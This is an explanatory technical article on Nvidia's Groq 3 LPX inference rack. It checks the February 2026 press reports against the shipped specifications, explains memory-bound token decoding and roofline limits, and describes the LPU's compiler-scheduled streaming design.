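# Nvidia's Groq-based LPX inference rack: on-chip memory, LPU chips and rack design

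## What was reported in February 2026, and the terms needed to read it

NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX (LPX) is a rack for running large language models, the AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants. NVIDIA developed it to work beside its racks of GPUs (graphics processing units), the general-purpose processors that run most of these models. An LPX rack contains 256 Language Processing Units (LPUs), a type of chip that the company Groq invented. An LPU has its working memory on the processor chip itself, in a fast form of memory called SRAM, whereas a GPU fetches most of its data from separate memory chips. NVIDIA sells the rack for inference (running a finished model to answer requests), especially when a person or another program is waiting for each word.

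Details of the LPX rack appeared in the press at the end of February 2026, about two weeks before NVIDIA announced it. Press summaries, including a short digest on the news site NewsBytes, listed hundreds of megabytes of SRAM on each chip, a memory bandwidth of 80 terabytes per second, 256 LPUs per rack, liquid cooling, and circuit boards with Q-glass, a quartz glass cloth that reduces signal loss at high frequency. Most of these details turned out to be right, but the bandwidth figure was wrong because of where it came from.

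### Where the details came from

The Wall Street Journal reported on Friday, 27 February that NVIDIA was preparing such a machine. According to Reuters' *Nvidia plans new chip to speed AI processing, WSJ reports* (2026), the newspaper's sources described an inference system with a Groq-designed chip, which NVIDIA would unveil in March at GTC, its developer conference in San Jose. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is working on a top-secret AI inference chip* (2026) adds that OpenAI had early access to the chip and wanted it for Codex, its programming tool. But that longer account does not give the memory size, bandwidth or number of chips, or mention boards or cooling, so the technical details probably did not come from the Journal.

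Some retellings guessed at the missing details. Longport's *NVIDIA will launch a "new inference chip" incorporating Groq LPU design*, a summary on an investors' website, added three-dimensional stacking and suggested that the chip might belong to Feynman, a later generation of NVIDIA hardware. NVIDIA instead released the chip with its Vera Rubin generation. A different LPU, the LP40, is to accompany Feynman in 2028, according to KGI's *GTC 2026 reaffirms positive trends for liquid cooling, power racks & CPO* (2026), a broker's report on the conference.

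The earliest dated source for the hardware details, which came through the supply chain, is the chip-industry newsletter SEMIVISION (2026). Its 28 February article, *GTC 2026 Outlook*, reported that the first LPX racks would hold 64 LPUs and that NVIDIA would introduce a larger rack of 256 around the time of GTC. It also described liquid cooling and circuit boards with 52 layers of M9, a high grade of the copper-clad sheet used to make such boards, reinforced with Q-glass cloth. SEMIVISION stated in one passage that the 52-layer boards were part of the new rack, but in another, citing unnamed people in the circuit-board industry, that NVIDIA "is evaluating" M9 material. The claim about cooling seems to be partly a deduction, since SEMIVISION argued that 256 chips running together would produce tens of kilowatts of heat and that LPX therefore used liquid.

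Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who surveys electronics suppliers, gave much the same account. Deep News' *Ming-Chi Kuo* attributes to him the rise from 64 to 256 LPUs per rack, the M9 material and the quartz cloth. The February reports did not get these details from Kuo's survey, which GMT8 Press' *Guo Mingqi* (2026) dates to 16 March, the day of NVIDIA's announcement.

Two other pre-launch pieces are undated, so the number 256 may have circulated somewhat before SEMIVISION's article. Zuhair (2026), in *NVIDIA May Finally Abandon Its “One GPU Does Everything” Mantra*, mentioned configurations of 64, 128 or 256 LPUs, and imagined them all in a single tray of a GPU rack. An anonymous investor posting as NLST described 16 trays of 16 LPUs each, also 256 in total, on M9 boards. NVIDIA's actual rack has 32 trays of eight. NLST is a weak source, but a correct total with the wrong layout is roughly what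 one would expect from someone who had heard about an earlier plan.

### The licensing deal and the dates

NVIDIA obtained Groq's technology in December 2025. The Wall Street Journal and the New York Times both reported the deal on 24 December, according to a letter to NVIDIA from US senators Warren and Blumenthal. NVIDIA took a non-exclusive licence, so Groq can still license the technology to others, and hired Groq's founding chief executive, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and its engineering team. The price is usually given as $20 billion, which is best treated as a press figure. SiliconANGLE stated it as fact, but morethanmoore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026) called it unconfirmed. Groq still exists as a company. NVIDIA buys the LPUs from it, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026), and Groq also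 runs a cloud service that plans to be among the first users of LPX.

NVIDIA announced the rack at GTC on 16 March 2026 and promised it for the second half of the year. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026) is the most useful record of the announcement and draws on a briefing by Ian Buck, the NVIDIA vice president responsible for data-center computing. On 24 August, NVIDIA (2026) said LPX was in full production and named the cloud company Nebius as its first adopter. Buck had already used the phrase "full production" in March, but he was referring to the seven chips in the Vera Rubin platform, including the LPU, rather than to LPX as a product.

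### How a language model produces text

Most of the February figures are about memory, and they are hard to interpret without knowing roughly what a language model stores there. The definitions below follow *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), a survey of the field, unless another source is cited.

A model reads and writes *tokens*, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Inside the model, each token becomes a long list of numbers. The model's *weights*, also called parameters, are the numbers it uses to transform those lists. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while the model answers requests. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, has 70 billion weights, which occupy 140 gigabytes at two bytes each.

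The weights are divided among a stack of *layers* that share the same structure, and each token passes through every layer in order. Each layer has two main parts.

*Attention* is the part in which a token takes in information from the tokens before it. For each token the layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens and its own, converts the resulting scores into proportions that add up to one, and then mixes the values in those proportions. In the standard notation

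Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V stand for the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into proportions. A pronoun late in a sentence can in this way pick up information from the name to which it refers.

The other part is the *feed-forward network*, or FFN. It transforms each token separately by multiplying the token's numbers by large fixed tables of weights. In an ordinary model, the FFNs hold about two thirds of the weights.

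Many recent models use a variant called *mixture of experts*, or MoE. Each layer has several feed-forward networks, the experts, and a small gating network that picks a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, from the French company Mistral, has 46.7 billion weights and uses 12.9 billion of them for each token. This reduces arithmetic but not memory use, because the next token may need different experts and so all of them must stay in memory. SEMIVISION guessed in February that LPUs might run the gating networks while GPUs computed the experts. NVIDIA's technical post on the rack describes nearly the reverse, with LPUs computing the experts and other feed-forward networks and GPUs handling attention.

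A model answers a request in two stages. In *prefill*, it processes the whole prompt, many tokens at once. In *decode*, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each new token has to go through all the layers before the model can start on the next. Decode speed therefore determines how fast the answer appears, and LPX is designed to speed up this stage.

During decode, attention needs the keys and values of every earlier token again and again. The system stores them so as not to recompute them, and this store is the *KV cache* (for key and value). Its size in bytes is

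2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 is there because each token leaves both a key and a value, and the heads are parallel copies of the attention calculation within a layer. Everything in this product except the number of tokens is fixed once the designers have settled the model and its number format, so the cache grows in proportion to the length of the conversation. For Llama 3 70B it takes 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes at about 128,000. The weights, by comparison, take the same space however long the text is.

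*Batch size* is the number of requests a chip processes together in one step. All requests in a batch use the same weights, but each has its own KV cache.

### Memory capacity and memory bandwidth

A memory's *capacity* is how much data it can hold, in megabytes (MB), gigabytes (GB, a thousand megabytes) or terabytes (TB, a thousand gigabytes). Its *bandwidth* is how much data can move between it and the processor each second, measured here in terabytes per second (TB/s). In the February reports, "hundreds of megabytes" is a capacity and "80 TB/s" is a bandwidth.

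SRAM is memory that sits on the same piece of silicon as the processor's arithmetic units. This gives it very high bandwidth, but a bit of SRAM takes up far more chip area than a bit of DRAM, the main memory of ordinary computers. DRAM is slower and usually comes as separate chips. HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, consists of stacks of DRAM chips right beside a GPU, with a much wider connection than ordinary DRAM has.

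According to Buck's figures in CRN's report, one LPU has 500 MB of SRAM with 150 TB/s of bandwidth, and one Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM with 22 TB/s. The Rubin GPU is the processor in the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack that LPX works with. The GPU can hold 576 times as much data, but the LPU can read its data about seven times as fast. At these rates, an LPU could read its entire SRAM in a little over 3 microseconds, while the GPU would need about 13 milliseconds to read all its HBM.

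The number of chips in the rack matters because each chip has little on-chip memory. At two bytes per weight, the weights of Llama 3 70B would fill 280 LPUs, more than a rack holds. At one byte per weight, a common level of compression, they would fill 140. NVIDIA's product page also lists 12 TB of DDR5, an ordinary type of DRAM, in addition to the rack's 128 GB of SRAM.

### The February figures against the shipped rack

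NVIDIA calls the chip in the shipped rack the Groq 3 LPU, model number LP30. The table below compares the details reported in February with this chip and with Groq's first LPU, built years before the deal. A dash marks the rows about the rack and its parts, which have no equivalent for the first chip.

| | Reported in February 2026 | Groq's first chip | Shipped product |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM per chip | Hundreds of megabytes | 230 MB | 500 MB |
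| SRAM bandwidth per chip | 80 TB/s | 80 TB/s | 150 TB/s |
| LPUs per rack | 256 | – | 256, in 32 trays of eight |
| Cooling | Liquid | – | Liquid |
| Circuit boards | 52 layers, M9 with Q-glass | – | Same description from KGI; no material in NVIDIA's specifications |

The 80 TB/s figure is the SRAM bandwidth of Groq's first chip. Groq (2022) gave it in lecture slides, along with an SRAM capacity of 220 MB. Later sources such as Notebookcheck pair the same bandwidth with 230 MB. The two capacities are probably the same number in different units, since 220 binary megabytes of 1,048,576 bytes each are just under 231 million bytes. Groq's *What is a Language Processing Unit?* (2024) also gives SRAM bandwidth as "upwards of 80 terabytes/second" and describes the company's then-current chips as made with an older, 14-nanometer process.

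The 80 TB/s figure reported for the new machine probably came from Groq's material on its older chip. NVIDIA published no specifications for the new chip until 16 March, but Groq's own material was available to anyone describing an LPU in February. The web version of Groq's *What is a Language Processing Unit?* still gave 80 TB/s in 2026, and SEMIVISION named that paper in its passage on the LPU. The number could instead have come from a leaked specification for the new chip, but that specification would have been wrong by almost half and have matched the old chip by coincidence.

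The capacity in the February reports does not help to decide the question, because "hundreds of megabytes" describes 230 and 500 equally well. (SEMIVISION also wrote "hundreds of megabits" in one place. A megabit is an eighth of a megabyte, so that wording fits neither chip and must be a slip.)

Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* repeated the mistake after the launch, listing the new 500 MB chip at approximately 80 TB/s. NVIDIA's totals for the tray and rack rule this out. Eight chips at 150 TB/s make 1,200 TB/s, the same as the 1.2 petabytes per second that NVIDIA lists for a tray. The rack's 256 chips make 38.4 petabytes per second, which NVIDIA rounds to 40. At 80 TB/s per chip, the rack would reach only about 20 petabytes per second.

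The claim that LPUs have a tenfold speed advantage is based on the old bandwidth figure, so it also needs correcting. Groq's 2024 paper compared the LPU's 80 TB/s with about 8 TB/s for a GPU's HBM and concluded that LPUs had an advantage of "up to 10X". Between that comparison and the launch of LPX, the LPU's bandwidth rose by a factor of 1.9 and the GPU's by about 2.8, so the ratio is now closer to seven.

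NVIDIA confirmed the number of LPUs and the liquid cooling in March. Its technical post describes 32 liquid-cooled trays with eight LPUs in each. SEMIVISION was right about the liquid cooling but seems to have badly underestimated the heat. It expected tens of kilowatts per rack, while KGI puts the figure at 11.1 kilowatts per tray, which would come to about 355 kilowatts for a rack with every tray at that level.

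No such confirmation exists for the Q-glass. NVIDIA's technical post and product page describe the chips, the memory and the links between chips, but name no board material. KGI, a broker, repeated the 52-layer M9 description in a report to investors three days after the launch, but the claim still needs separate evidence from the companies that make the boards and their materials.

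## Why generating tokens is limited by memory, and what on-chip SRAM changes

A processor that generates text for one person spends most of its time waiting for data. For each new token, it has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and it does very little arithmetic with each one. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) states that decode time on GPUs generally depends on moving bytes out of HBM rather than on arithmetic. The minimum time for a decode step is therefore the model's size divided by the memory bandwidth.

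### The shortest possible decode step

One decode step uses every weight in the model (or, in a mixture of experts, every weight of the experts it picks). A GPU has some on-chip SRAM, which it uses as a cache, but too little to hold all these weights from one step to the next. The A100, an NVIDIA GPU from 2020, has about 40 MB in its main cache, while the weights of even a small model such as Llama 2 7B take up about 13.5 GB. By the time the GPU finishes the last layer, the first layer's weights are no longer in the cache, so the GPU must fetch them from HBM again for the next token.

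Attention also has to read the KV cache of every request in the batch. Adding the two kinds of data and dividing by the rate at which memory delivers them gives

step time ≥ (weights + batch size × KV cache per request) ÷ memory bandwidth

with weights and cache in bytes. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) uses the same formula for a single request. It is a lower bound because it assumes that the memory runs at its peak rate without a pause and that the chip does everything else while the data is arriving.

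Gemma 4 31B, the Google model in NVIDIA's launch benchmark of LPX, has 31 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up 31 GB. This example leaves out the KV cache for now.

In March, Buck put the GPU's memory bandwidth at 22 TB/s, CRN reported, but NVIDIA's product page for the Vera Rubin NVL72 now lists 19.2 TB/s per GPU. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* describes a cut to about 20 TB/s and links it to limits at the memory suppliers, which would explain most of the change. With the lower GPU figure, one LPU reads its memory nearly eight times as fast as one Rubin GPU, instead of about seven.

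| | Bandwidth per chip | Time to read 31 GB | Time to read the whole memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Rubin GPU, as announced | 22 TB/s | 1.4 ms | 13 ms |
| One Rubin GPU, as now listed | 19.2 TB/s | 1.6 ms | 15 ms |
| 72 Rubin GPUs, as announced | 22 TB/s | 20 µs | 13 ms |
| 72 Rubin GPUs, as now listed | 19.2 TB/s | 22 µs | 15 ms |
| 256 LPUs as shipped (500 MB each) | 150 TB/s | 0.8 µs | 3.3 µs |
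| 256 LPUs like Groq's first chip (230 MB each) | 80 TB/s | 1.5 µs | 2.9 µs |

A millisecond (ms) is a thousandth of a second, and a microsecond (µs) is a millionth. The rows with many chips assume the ideal case, in which every chip holds an equal share of the weights and all the chips read at once. Each of the 256 LPUs then reads only 121 MB.

The last column does not depend on the number of chips, since adding chips adds capacity and bandwidth in the same proportion. It gives the maximum tokens per second for each user when a model fills the memory and uses all its weights for each token. On Rubin GPUs that limit is 67, whether the model fills one GPU or 72. To go faster, an operator has to spread the model over more GPUs and leave much of each GPU's memory unread in every step. This problem hardly arises on an LPU, which has so little memory relative to its bandwidth that it can read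 its entire memory 300,000 times a second.

The shipped chip takes slightly longer to read its entire memory than the chip whose bandwidth appeared in the February reports, 3.3 microseconds instead of 2.9, because its capacity grew more than its bandwidth. It still reads a model of fixed size faster, since that time depends only on bandwidth. A rack of 256 old chips would take almost twice as long to read the 31 GB.

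SRAM gives this advantage only for data already stored in it. *LazyWeights* (2026), a paper on running models on small devices, adds a second term to the time of a step, equal to the bytes that do not fit in memory divided by the bandwidth of the slower storage that holds them. When a model is too big for memory, this term makes up most of the step time, and the speed of the main memory matters little. The same would happen to an LPU that had to fetch part of its weights from ordinary DRAM at every step. The rack's 12 TB of DDR5 therefore cannot replace additional SRAM during decode, although it is nearly a hundred times larger than the rack's SRAM.

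Keeping data on the chip also saves energy. According to Patel and Singh, one 64-bit read from off-chip DRAM takes about 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an arithmetic operation on the chip takes a few picojoules. Those are rough values for much older chips, and HBM sits closer to the processor than ordinary DRAM, so the gap is probably smaller for a Rubin GPU.

### What a batch shares and what it does not

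If ten people are using a model at once, the chip can fetch a weight, apply it to all ten current tokens, and then fetch the next one. It still has to read ten separate KV caches. Dividing the data in one step by the number of tokens it produces gives

data read per token = weights ÷ batch size + KV cache per request

Only the first term shrinks as the batch grows. For Llama 3 70B, whose weights take up 140 GB at two bytes each, the sum is as follows.

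| Requests in the batch | With about 4,000 tokens of text each | With about 128,000 tokens of text each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141 GB | 183 GB |
| 10 | 15.3 GB | 56.9 GB |
| 100 | 2.7 GB | 44.3 GB |

Increasing the batch from one user to a hundred cuts the data per token by a factor of more than 50 with short texts, but only by a factor of four with long texts, where no batch size can bring it below the 42.9 GB of each user's own cache. Three such caches would also fill the SRAM of an entire LPX rack, leaving no room for weights.

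How soon the cache starts to matter depends on the model. *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding* (2026) gives figures for Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. At batch size 1, the cache accounts for 0.5 percent of the data the chip reads in each step when the text is 512 tokens long, and 24.2 percent at about 32,000 tokens. Even at that length, the feed-forward weights alone account for more than half. For one user with a text of moderate length, the chip therefore still reads mostly weights, and the cache exceeds them only with very long texts or large batches.

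Cache reads also add up over a long answer. *SLIM* (2026), a model for predicting how fast a server will answer requests, calculates the total for a whole answer. With a prompt of P tokens and an answer of A tokens, the chip reads roughly P × A + A²/2 tokens' worth of cache, because it rereads the whole cache for each new token. The total rises in proportion to the length of the prompt, but the second term grows with the square of the length of the answer, so cache reads increase quickly for models that write long chains of reasoning before they reply. For a short reply to a very long document, the first term dominates.

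Model designers have responded by shrinking the cache. In the original form of attention, each attention head has its own keys and values. In *grouped-query attention*, which Patel and Singh describe as the default in the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, several heads share one set. At about 128,000 tokens, Llama 2 7B, which does not share keys and values between heads, would need 68.7 GB of cache, while the slightly larger Llama 3 8B, which does, needs 17.2 GB. DeepSeek's models go further by storing a compressed version of the keys and values, about a tenth of the original size.

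Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel (2026), in *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators*, measured how batching affects step time and total output by running Llama 2 7B on one A100 with different batch sizes and text lengths. With prompts and answers of 100 tokens each, the GPU took 11.9 ms per step for one request and 14.9 ms for 32. Each step took about a quarter longer but produced 32 tokens instead of one, so total output rose from 84 tokens per second to 2,144.

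With prompts and answers of 1,600 tokens each, the same batch of 32 requests produced only 553 tokens per second. Some of the loss comes from reading the larger caches. The rest comes from requests waiting for memory, because the batch needed cache space for 102,400 tokens and the GPU had room for 45,584.

The same researchers ran the model on 72 cards with Groq's first chip, one request at a time. The weights took up 12.56 of the 15.42 GiB of SRAM across the cards, and one request at the model's full length could need another 2 GiB, which left too little room for a second. The Groq cards produced about 330 tokens per second, four times as many as the A100 did with one request. At batch sizes above four, the A100 produced more tokens per second in total, but each of its users still waited longer for each token.

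### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

A larger batch raises the amount of arithmetic in a step without raising the amount of weight data, so at some batch size arithmetic must become the limit instead. The *roofline model*, a standard way of estimating how fast a program can run on a given chip, shows where. It rests on *arithmetic intensity*, the number of arithmetic operations a program performs for each byte it reads. In the form that Patel and Singh give,

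achievable operations per second = the smaller of (peak operations per second) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Plotted against intensity, this limit slopes upward and then turns flat, like the edge of a roof. On the slope, memory bandwidth limits the program's speed, and on the flat part, the chip's peak rate of arithmetic does. The corner lies where the intensity equals that peak rate divided by the memory bandwidth.

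During decode, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. For a batch of B requests, the intensity for the weights is therefore 2B operations per byte at one byte per weight, or B at two bytes per weight.

NVIDIA lists 315 PFLOPS for an LPX rack, where one PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations per second. ServeTheHome reports that this figure is for FP8, a one-byte number format. The rack has 256 LPUs, so each provides 1.23 PFLOPS. Dividing that rate by the LPU's memory bandwidth of 150 TB/s gives 8.2 operations per byte, which corresponds to a batch of about four. The table compares the LPU with three other chips. The A100 figures come from Usami and colleagues, and the arithmetic rate of Groq's first chip comes from *AI Accelerators for Large Language Model Inference* (Sharma, 2025). One TFLOPS is a thousandth of a PFLOPS, and FP16 is a two-byte format.

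| Chip | Peak arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Operations per byte at the corner | Batch size at the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq's first chip | 188 TFLOPS (FP16) | 80 TB/s | 2.4 | about 2 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 1.23 PFLOPS (FP8) | 150 TB/s | 8.2 | about 4 |
| A100 | 312 TFLOPS (FP16) | 1.6 TB/s | 195 | 195 |
| Rubin GPU | 17.5 PFLOPS (FP8) | 19.2 TB/s | 911 | about 456 |

With the announced bandwidth of 22 TB/s, the Rubin GPU would reach the corner at a batch of about 398, which changes little.

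The LPU's clock runs at 1.5 GHz, or 1.5 billion ticks per second, according to a December article on quantum computing by NVIDIA (2026). In one tick, the chip can read 100,000 bytes from its SRAM and carry out about 410,000 pairs of one multiplication and one addition. With one user, each byte is used in only one pair, so three quarters of the arithmetic units are idle. With four users, nearly all of them are busy. A Rubin GPU serving one user would leave more than 99.7 percent of its FP8 arithmetic capacity idle while it waited for data from HBM.

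The A100 measurements agree with this calculation. In prefill, a prompt of 1,600 tokens acts on the weights like a batch of 1,600, far to the right of the corner. The A100 processed such a prompt in 104 ms, which works out at about two thirds of its peak arithmetic rate. When it decoded a single request with the same model, it used less than 0.4 percent of that peak. The Groq cards took 4,072 ms for the prompt because the program Groq supplied sent one token at a time through the model, and so read all the weights 1,600 times.

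The effect on users depends on how many of them share the machine. Up to the corner, another request adds almost no time to a step beyond that needed for its KV cache. On a GPU this holds for hundreds of requests, and a provider has good reason to keep adding them because the cost of each token falls. On an LPU it holds only for the first four, and each request after that makes the step longer for everyone.

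An LPX rack has about 28 times the memory bandwidth of a Vera Rubin NVL72 and a quarter of its FP8 arithmetic. With the 31 GB model, again without KV caches, the shortest possible step on LPX is 0.8 microseconds up to a batch of four, then grows by about 0.2 microseconds with each additional request. On the NVL72 it stays at 22 microseconds until the batch reaches about 456. The two racks are equal at a batch of about 114, and at 456 LPX would need 90 microseconds, four times as long as the GPUs. Neither rack comes close to these times in practice, so the real crossover may come at a different batch size. NVIDIA describes the same general tradeoff. According to ServeTheHome's account of its talk at Hot Chips, a chip-design conference, GPUs remain the more efficient choice when only total output matters and long delays are acceptable.

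Mixture-of-experts models favor the LPU more than ordinary models do. Mixtral 8×7B sends each token to two of its eight experts, so in a batch of 456 each expert receives an average of 114 tokens. Each expert's weights are then reused a quarter as much as they would be in an ordinary model, and a Rubin GPU would need a batch of about 1,800 to reach the corner. Newer models with more experts and a smaller share of them active need even larger batches. An LPU running Mixtral's experts would reach its corner at about 16 requests.

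Attention behaves differently because each request adds its own cache to read as well as its own arithmetic. Adding requests increases both in proportion, so the arithmetic intensity doesn't change. Patel and Singh conclude that attention in decode remains limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size. Sharing keys and values among several heads does raise the intensity, because the chip uses each byte once for every head in the group, but the gain is fixed by the group size the model's designers choose. Based on bandwidth alone, the KV cache would be an even better candidate for SRAM than the weights, but its size is the obstacle.

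Whether decode is memory-bound also depends on the chip. *LazyWeights* describes two small boards for running models outside data centers. On one, the time per token follows the number of bytes read, but on the other, which does arithmetic much more slowly, reading fewer bytes saves little time. An LPU with a batch of ten or more is somewhat like the second board, though far faster.

### What the bound leaves out

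GPUs come fairly close to the bandwidth bound. For Llama 2 7B on an A100, the bound is 8.4 ms per token. Usami and colleagues measured 11.9 ms with short texts, so the GPU ran at about 70 percent of the speed its memory allows. The 72 Groq cards had a combined bandwidth of 5,760 TB/s, so their bound was 2.3 microseconds per token, but they took about 3 ms, roughly 1,300 times as long. The Groq system had 3,600 times the GPU's bandwidth but generated tokens only four times as fast.

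LPX has the same kind of gap. In August, NVIDIA published a benchmark result of 3,400 tokens per second with Gemma 4 31B. That is about 290 microseconds per token, while reading the weights takes 0.8 microseconds. The benchmark used texts of 100,000 tokens, so the rack also had to read a large KV cache. This cannot explain the gap, because reading every byte of the rack's SRAM for each token would take only 3.3 microseconds.

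Most of the missing time must therefore go to things the formula ignores, including the order of the work and communication between chips. A layer cannot start until the previous one has finished, and within a layer the feed-forward network has to wait for attention. The bound of 0.8 microseconds is about 1,200 cycles of the LPU's clock. In a model with 60 layers, that would leave 20 cycles per layer for 256 chips to do their share of the work and exchange results.

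NVIDIA mentions an alternative to perfect sharing, in which different chips hold different layers of the model. A token then passes from chip to chip, and only the chips holding the current layer read data for it. If only one chip works on the token at a time, the 31 GB are read at the bandwidth of a single LPU, and the token takes at least 0.21 ms, compared with 1.6 ms for the same arrangement on Rubin GPUs. The other chips can process other users' tokens in the meantime, so the rack's total output need not fall, but their bandwidth doesn't speed up this user's token.

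Little can be concluded from how close 0.21 ms is to the measured 0.29 ms, because a real layout can combine the two methods, and techniques such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check, can produce more than one token per step. Measured times can also be far above the calculated minimum. The older Groq system's cards, working one chip at a time, would have needed at least 0.17 ms for Llama 2 7B, and they took about 18 times that.

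Some of the delay in that system came from outside the chips, because after each step a CPU in one of the nine host computers chose the next token and sent it to the others. The time per token stayed between 2.98 and 3.05 ms at every text length tested, while the A100 slowed from 11.9 to 13.6 ms as its cache grew. Usami and colleagues attribute this steadiness to Groq's compiler, which fixes the order and timing of every operation before the program starts.

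## How the LPU computes on a schedule fixed in advance

The compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the LPU, determines in advance the clock cycle in which each instruction starts and where its data will be at that moment. The LPU doesn't adjust this timing while it runs, so the same program takes the same number of cycles every time. Engineers call this *deterministic execution*.

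Abts, Ross and colleagues published the design in *Think Fast* (2020) while they were at Groq, and tested it on image recognition. They called the chip a *tensor streaming processor*, which Groq later renamed the LPU. NVIDIA still refers developers to the paper in its March post on LPX. The part counts below are for Groq's first chip, since NVIDIA has published few such details about the LP30.

### Slices and streams

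A typical multicore processor consists of many copies of one core, each with its own instruction control, arithmetic units and a little memory. Groq's engineers instead gave each of these functions its own column of the chip, called a *slice*. Data moves horizontally across the slices, instructions move vertically up through them, and an operation takes place where they meet.

A slice is a stack of 20 tiles. Each tile handles 16 bytes at a time, so a whole slice handles a *vector* of 320 bytes. Vectors travel on *streams*, 32 running east and 32 running west. Like a conveyor belt, a stream moves everything on it one place along at every clock tick. Each slice on the way can read a vector, replace it with a result or let it pass, and a vector that no slice replaces eventually falls off the edge of the chip. The hardware keeps no record of where a vector came from or where it is going. An instruction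 that came one cycle late would read different data.

The vector arithmetic units are in the middle of the chip, with memory on both sides. The units that rearrange data and multiply matrices are toward the left and right edges.

| Unit | What it does | On Groq's first chip |
|---|---|---|
| Memory (MEM) | Stores vectors in SRAM and puts them on streams | 88 slices of about 2.5 MB |
| Matrix (MXM) | Multiplies vectors by tables of weights | Four arrays of 320 × 320 multipliers |
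| Vector (VXM) | Does arithmetic on each number separately | 16 arithmetic units for each of 320 positions |
| Switch (SXM) | Shifts, reorders and transposes the numbers in vectors | One on each side |
| Instruction control | Issues instructions to the slices | 144 queues |

According to NVIDIA's March post, the LP30 has the same four kinds of processing and memory unit as Groq's first chip, and the same 320-byte vectors. The post doesn't give the number of multipliers, but it can be inferred from the chip's speed. Four 320 × 320 arrays can do 409,600 multiply-adds per cycle, which matches the roughly 410,000 calculated earlier for the LP30. The LP30 therefore almost certainly has as many multipliers as the first chip, and runs them faster.

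### One vector through a matrix multiplication

In a feed-forward network, the chip multiplies a token's list of numbers by a table of weights and then applies an *activation function*, a simple formula that changes each result separately. A piece of such a list might be 320 numbers long, with one byte per number.

The weights must be loaded first. Memory slices send them on 16 streams, which fill a 320 × 320 array in 20 cycles. Using all its streams, the chip can load all four arrays in under 40 cycles, including the time the weights take to travel from memory.

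Next, the memory slice that holds the token's vector receives a Read instruction specifying an address, a stream and a direction. The instruction reaches the bottom tile first and moves up one tile per cycle, so the bottom 16 bytes leave first and the top 16 bytes leave 19 cycles later. The vector therefore crosses the chip as a slanted line. Every later instruction moves up its own slice at the same pace, so it reaches each tile as that tile's part of the vector arrives.

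The matrix unit has 320 columns of weights. Each column multiplies the 320 numbers by its own weights and adds up the products, so the array produces 320 sums from 102,400 multiplications. Each sum needs four bytes, so the results travel back toward the middle of the chip on four streams. Real weight tables are much larger than 320 × 320, so the compiler cuts them into blocks, and the matrix unit adds up the partial sums.

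The vector unit picks up the sums as they pass, converts them back to one byte each and applies the activation function. Abts and colleagues used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Language models mostly use smoother functions, which the unit can compute with its exponential and multiplication instructions. A number can pass through several arithmetic units in a row, so intermediate results don't have to go back to memory.

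Finally, a Write instruction stores the vector in one of the memory slices along its path. If another chip performs the next step, a Send instruction sends the 320-byte vector over a C2C link (a direct connection between two LPUs), and a Receive instruction on the other chip stores it. This only works if the chips stay synchronized, and LPX has special hardware for this.

The streams also limit how much of the SRAM's bandwidth can reach the multipliers. With 32 streams of 320 bytes running toward each edge, at most 20,480 bytes of weights can enter the matrix units per cycle. At 1 GHz that is about 20 TB/s, a quarter of the 80 TB/s that Groq's later material gives for the first chip's SRAM. In the paper, Abts and colleagues calculate a lower SRAM bandwidth of about 55 TB/s at 1 GHz. Reaching 80 TB/s would take a 1.4 GHz clock, well above the chip's nominal 900 MHz, so Groq may have counted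 transfers differently in the later figure.

For the 72 Groq cards that Usami and colleagues tested, this raises the shortest possible decode step from 2.3 to about 9 microseconds, still far below the 3 ms they measured. NVIDIA's March post doesn't give the number of streams for the LP30. If the number is unchanged, weights reach the chip's multipliers at about 31 TB/s instead of 150 TB/s, and arithmetic becomes the limit at a batch size of about 20, rather than the 4 calculated from SRAM bandwidth alone.

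### What a GPU decides while it runs

On a GPU, the same multiplication is a *kernel*, a program for one operation or a few merged ones, and the host computer's CPU normally has to start it. This typically takes a few microseconds. The GPU then distributes the work over its cores, and the next kernel usually can't start until the slowest part of the current one has finished. Programmers shorten these gaps by merging kernels, or by recording a sequence of them once and replaying it.

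The gaps would still be a serious problem at LPX's speed. In NVIDIA's August benchmark, each token took about 290 microseconds. A model with 60 layers and five kernels per layer would have to run 300 kernels in that time, which leaves less than a microsecond for each kernel's work and the gap between it and the next.

While a kernel runs, a scheduler in each GPU core picks a group of threads (parallel strands of the program) whose data has arrived. Each read goes to a cache first and takes some tens of cycles if the data is there. If not, the request has to go out to HBM, and the read can take several hundred cycles. Requests from different cores also compete for the same paths, and circuits called arbiters make some of them wait. DRAM also pauses briefly at regular intervals to refresh its cells, which leak charge. A GPU with thousands of threads to choose from can usually do other work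 during these waits, but there is less other work available during decode for one user.

Abts and colleagues accept that caches and similar hardware help average speed "tremendously", but object that such hardware doesn't limit the worst case. They left out caches and arbiters and relied on SRAM, which needs no refreshing and takes the same time for every access. Instruction control takes less than 3 percent of their chip.

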